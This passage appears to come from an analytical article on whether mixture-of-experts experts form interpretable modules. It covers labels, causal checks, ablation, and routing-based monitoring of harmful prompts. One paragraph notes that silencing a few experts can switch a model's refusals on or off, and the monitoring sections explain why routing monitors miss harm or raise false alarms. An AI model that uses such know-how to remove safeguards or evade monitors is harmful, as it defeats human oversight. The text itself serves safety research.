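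These scores are not directly comparable with those of Herbst and colleagues, because F1 depends on the share of positive passages. Always answering "active" gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the passages are positive but only 0.26 when 15% are. Lasy and colleagues also used a stricter scorer. These results probably mean that a label can describe an expert's strongest outputs well but miss most of what the expert does, as their theory of superposed specialisation would predict. Their method, which builds each explanation from up to 45 features, raised the scores to 0.49 and 0.60.

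### The causal check

To test whether the labels describe something that affects the model's output, Herbst and colleagues chose 30 OLMoE experts at random from three layers. For each expert, a language model wrote 20 sentences based only on the expert's label. Each sentence had a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word that the expert should promote. In "the elephant in the room", for example, the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. The researchers estimated how much each expert in the layer directly raised the target word's score.

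In most cases, the labelled expert was the largest contributor or among the top eight. But OLMoE runs only eight experts in a layer on each token, and the rest contribute zero. Any selected expert that contributes positively to the target word is therefore in the top eight, so only first place is evidence of its importance relative to the others.

The control used sentences written for other experts in the same layer, and the router did not select the expert in 80% of these cases. This is roughly what chance would produce, since any given expert would be absent from 87.5% of tokens if the router used all 64 experts equally. But the router consistently selected the expert for the matching sentences, and this contrast shows that the labels predict routing on new text.

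Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, but they didn't remove any experts. The method adds up the direct effects of each expert's output on the final prediction, so it leaves out what later layers do with that output. It also can't show whether another expert would have promoted the same word if the first had been missing. The labels could therefore be accurate even if the experts aren't modules.

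### What modularity would add

A researcher can learn from a label what an expert tends to do. If the expert were a module, the researcher could also infer what the rest of the model doesn't need to do, or can't do. Several uses of interpretability depend on that information, though they don't all require the same property.

| Use | Property it requires | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a model part by part | Selective necessity, sufficiency and few interactions between parts | None of a whole model |
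| Narrowing the search for the cause of a behaviour | Sufficiency for that behaviour | EMO's small groups of experts |
| Removing an ability with known side effects | Selective necessity | GRAM's removable modules |
| Monitoring which parts are active | Specialised use, and necessity if inactivity is to be reassuring | Routing on harmful prompts in ordinary MoE models |

The first use, explaining a group of experts on its own, is the most ambitious. It requires a researcher to say what the group does without first explaining all the other experts. Simon's nearly decomposable systems allow this because their parts interact weakly. In Wang and colleagues' preliminary test of modular updating, 32 of EMO's experts did not fully meet that condition. The team fine-tuned the 32 as a separate model and put them back among the other 96. The full model improved but didn't match the 32 on their own,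 so what the group could do evidently depended on which other experts were available.

An engineer can narrow down the cause of an error without examining every expert. Suppose a model gives a dangerous drug dose. The engineer can switch off half of the experts and ask again. If the model still gives the same wrong dose, the missing half isn't needed to produce the error, and the engineer can repeat the test on the remaining half. After three successful rounds, only the shared parts and an eighth of the experts are left to examine.

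This procedure works only if the model still functions with few experts. With most of its experts removed, an ordinary MoE model may stop giving the wrong dose only because it can no longer answer medical questions at all. EMO is better suited to the procedure because it keeps most of its accuracy on a subject with an eighth of its experts. But nobody has reported using EMO to find the cause of an error, and the cause may be in the attention weights or the shared expert, which the search never removes.

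Researchers can also narrow the search for experts that contribute to a behaviour in ordinary MoE models, without assuming that the models are modular. Islam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 to follow users' preferences and trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on its activations from before and after fine-tuning. Only 157 features belonged mainly to the fine-tuned model. They found the experts that the router selected more often when those features were active. Across the models they studied, boosting such experts in the original model moved its behaviour towards that of the fine-tuned one. This method identifies experts that can contribute to the behaviour, but it doesn't rule out that other experts contribute too.

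Removing an ability requires selective necessity, because the ability has to disappear while the others remain. Wang and colleagues suggest that an application for children could leave out EMO's experts for gambling or adult content, and that developers could make biomedical knowledge available only to some users. EMO's tests of sufficiency don't show that this would work, because the rest of the model might also be able to answer biomedical questions. GRAM's tests come closer to testing selective necessity, but they measured only prediction error.

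The same property would help people who want to remove safeguards. Lasy and colleagues cite work by Fayyaz and co-authors in which silencing a small set of experts reliably switched a model's refusals of harmful requests on or off. Anyone who can download the weights could easily delete a well-isolated refusal module.

### Watching which experts are active

Monitoring is the least demanding proposal in practice, because the router's choices are already available every time a model runs. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a mathematics question while heavily using experts associated with creative writing or low-quality web pages. This mismatch could prompt someone to look more closely. They present monitoring as a future direction and have not tested it, so they report no rates of correct detections or false alarms.

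*RouteScan* (2026) provides some evidence from ordinary MoE models. It proposes auditing prompts by monitoring the GPUs that run the experts, without reading the prompts or the answers. The number of GPU threads launched for each expert closely tracked the number of tokens that expert received, so even someone who can't see inside the model can estimate how tokens were routed.

It is less clear whether routing reveals harmful requests. *RouteScan* used pairs of prompts with the same wording except for a few risk-related keywords. An algorithm that arranged the prompts by similarity of expert activity, without labels for harm, placed the two members of a pair close together. A second method, which used the labels, found a direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts. The routing therefore contains some information about harm, but harm is not its most obvious pattern. A monitor would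 need labelled examples and might fail on kinds of harm they didn't cover.

*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) found an even weaker signal. Mixtral has 256 experts across all its layers. On average, it took 151 of them to account for 80% of the routing on a harmless prompt and 154 on a harmful one. The use of individual experts also differed only modestly between the two groups. The paper concludes that its evidence doesn't support a small, fixed set of experts behind harmful behaviour. A monitor that watched only a few experts would therefore provide little evidence of harm in Mixtral. It might work better in EMO because EMO's routing follows subjects more closely, but it could still fail to distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone planning an attack if both asked about viruses.

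Rare events make monitoring harder. Suppose a group of experts is active on 95% of requests about dangerous virology and on 2% of all other requests. If 100 of 100,000 requests concern dangerous virology, a monitor that flags every request on which these experts are active catches 95 of the 100 and raises 1,998 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in twenty is correct, even though the experts are highly specialised.

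An inactive group is even harder to interpret. Unless the group is also necessary for a task, the model could be doing the task while the group is inactive. Qwen3-VL's vision-exclusive experts aren't necessary in this sense, so the model could still be using the picture if they were inactive.

### What would remain hidden

Even in a model with well-separated groups of experts, attention and the residual stream would still connect all the parts. In Qwen3-VL, each token runs 8 experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 in all. Counting only pairs in different layers, where the earlier expert can affect what the later one receives, gives

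$$\binom{48}{2}\times 8 \times 8 = 72{,}192$$

pairs for that token, before attention brings in anything from other positions. Most of these interactions may be negligible, but a researcher can't tell which ones from 384 separate labels. Nor does a record of routing reveal anything about shared experts, because they are active on every token.

A module can also be easy to remove but hard to understand. Removing GRAM's virology module shows what the model loses without it, but not how the module represents a virus or which facts it contains. This may be enough for many safety purposes, since an engineer can remove an ability without understanding it. Explaining why the model gave a particular answer about a virus still requires studying the module's internals, where superposition may again be a problem.

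Lasy and colleagues point out that, conversely, an expert could store each of its concepts cleanly while the router sends it many unrelated ones. Such an expert would have readable neurons but no single function.

Redundancy limits how much we can learn by studying one part of a model. If two groups of experts can do the same job, a correct account of one group is only half of the explanation. The number of experts is also a practical obstacle. Qwen3-VL has 6,144 experts, so about 307 would be mislabeled even if the labels were 95% accurate, and researchers would not know which ones.

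### When a wrong map is worse than none

A wrong map of a model does little harm if its user soon discovers the mistake. Suppose an engineer looking for the cause of a fault uses a map that points to a quarter of the experts, but the cause is elsewhere. If the engineer examines that quarter, finds nothing and then searches the rest, the total work is no greater than without the map.

The danger is greatest when nothing reveals the mistake. When Ge and colleagues removed the 727 vision-exclusive experts from Qwen3-VL, the model's prediction error on image captions changed by at most 0.02 nats. A developer who wants to stop the model from identifying people in photographs might disable these experts because a chart of routing makes them look like its visual system. If the developer trusted the chart and dropped other precautions, the model would be less safe than without the chart, because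 the developer would wrongly believe it could no longer process images.

A wrong label can also look convincing because it is partly right. One of the OLMoE labels describes an expert that predicts verbs of achievement and overcoming, such as "defeat" and "prevail". The expert was active in every passage that the scorer accepted using this label, but the scorer missed 90% of the passages where the expert was active, because the expert also handles ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call". Someone who checked the label only against examples that fit it would never find the error, and might conclude that the expert was irrelevant to a sentence about pulling a lever.

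Herbst and colleagues themselves recommend treating labels as tentative, testing them by ablation and on unusual inputs, and never relying on interpretability alone to guarantee safety. For Qwen3-VL, removing each expert separately would mean running a set of tests 6,144 times, and this could still miss the function of any expert that has a substitute. Removing groups of experts would reveal some of those functions, but only if the tests covered the relevant abilities.
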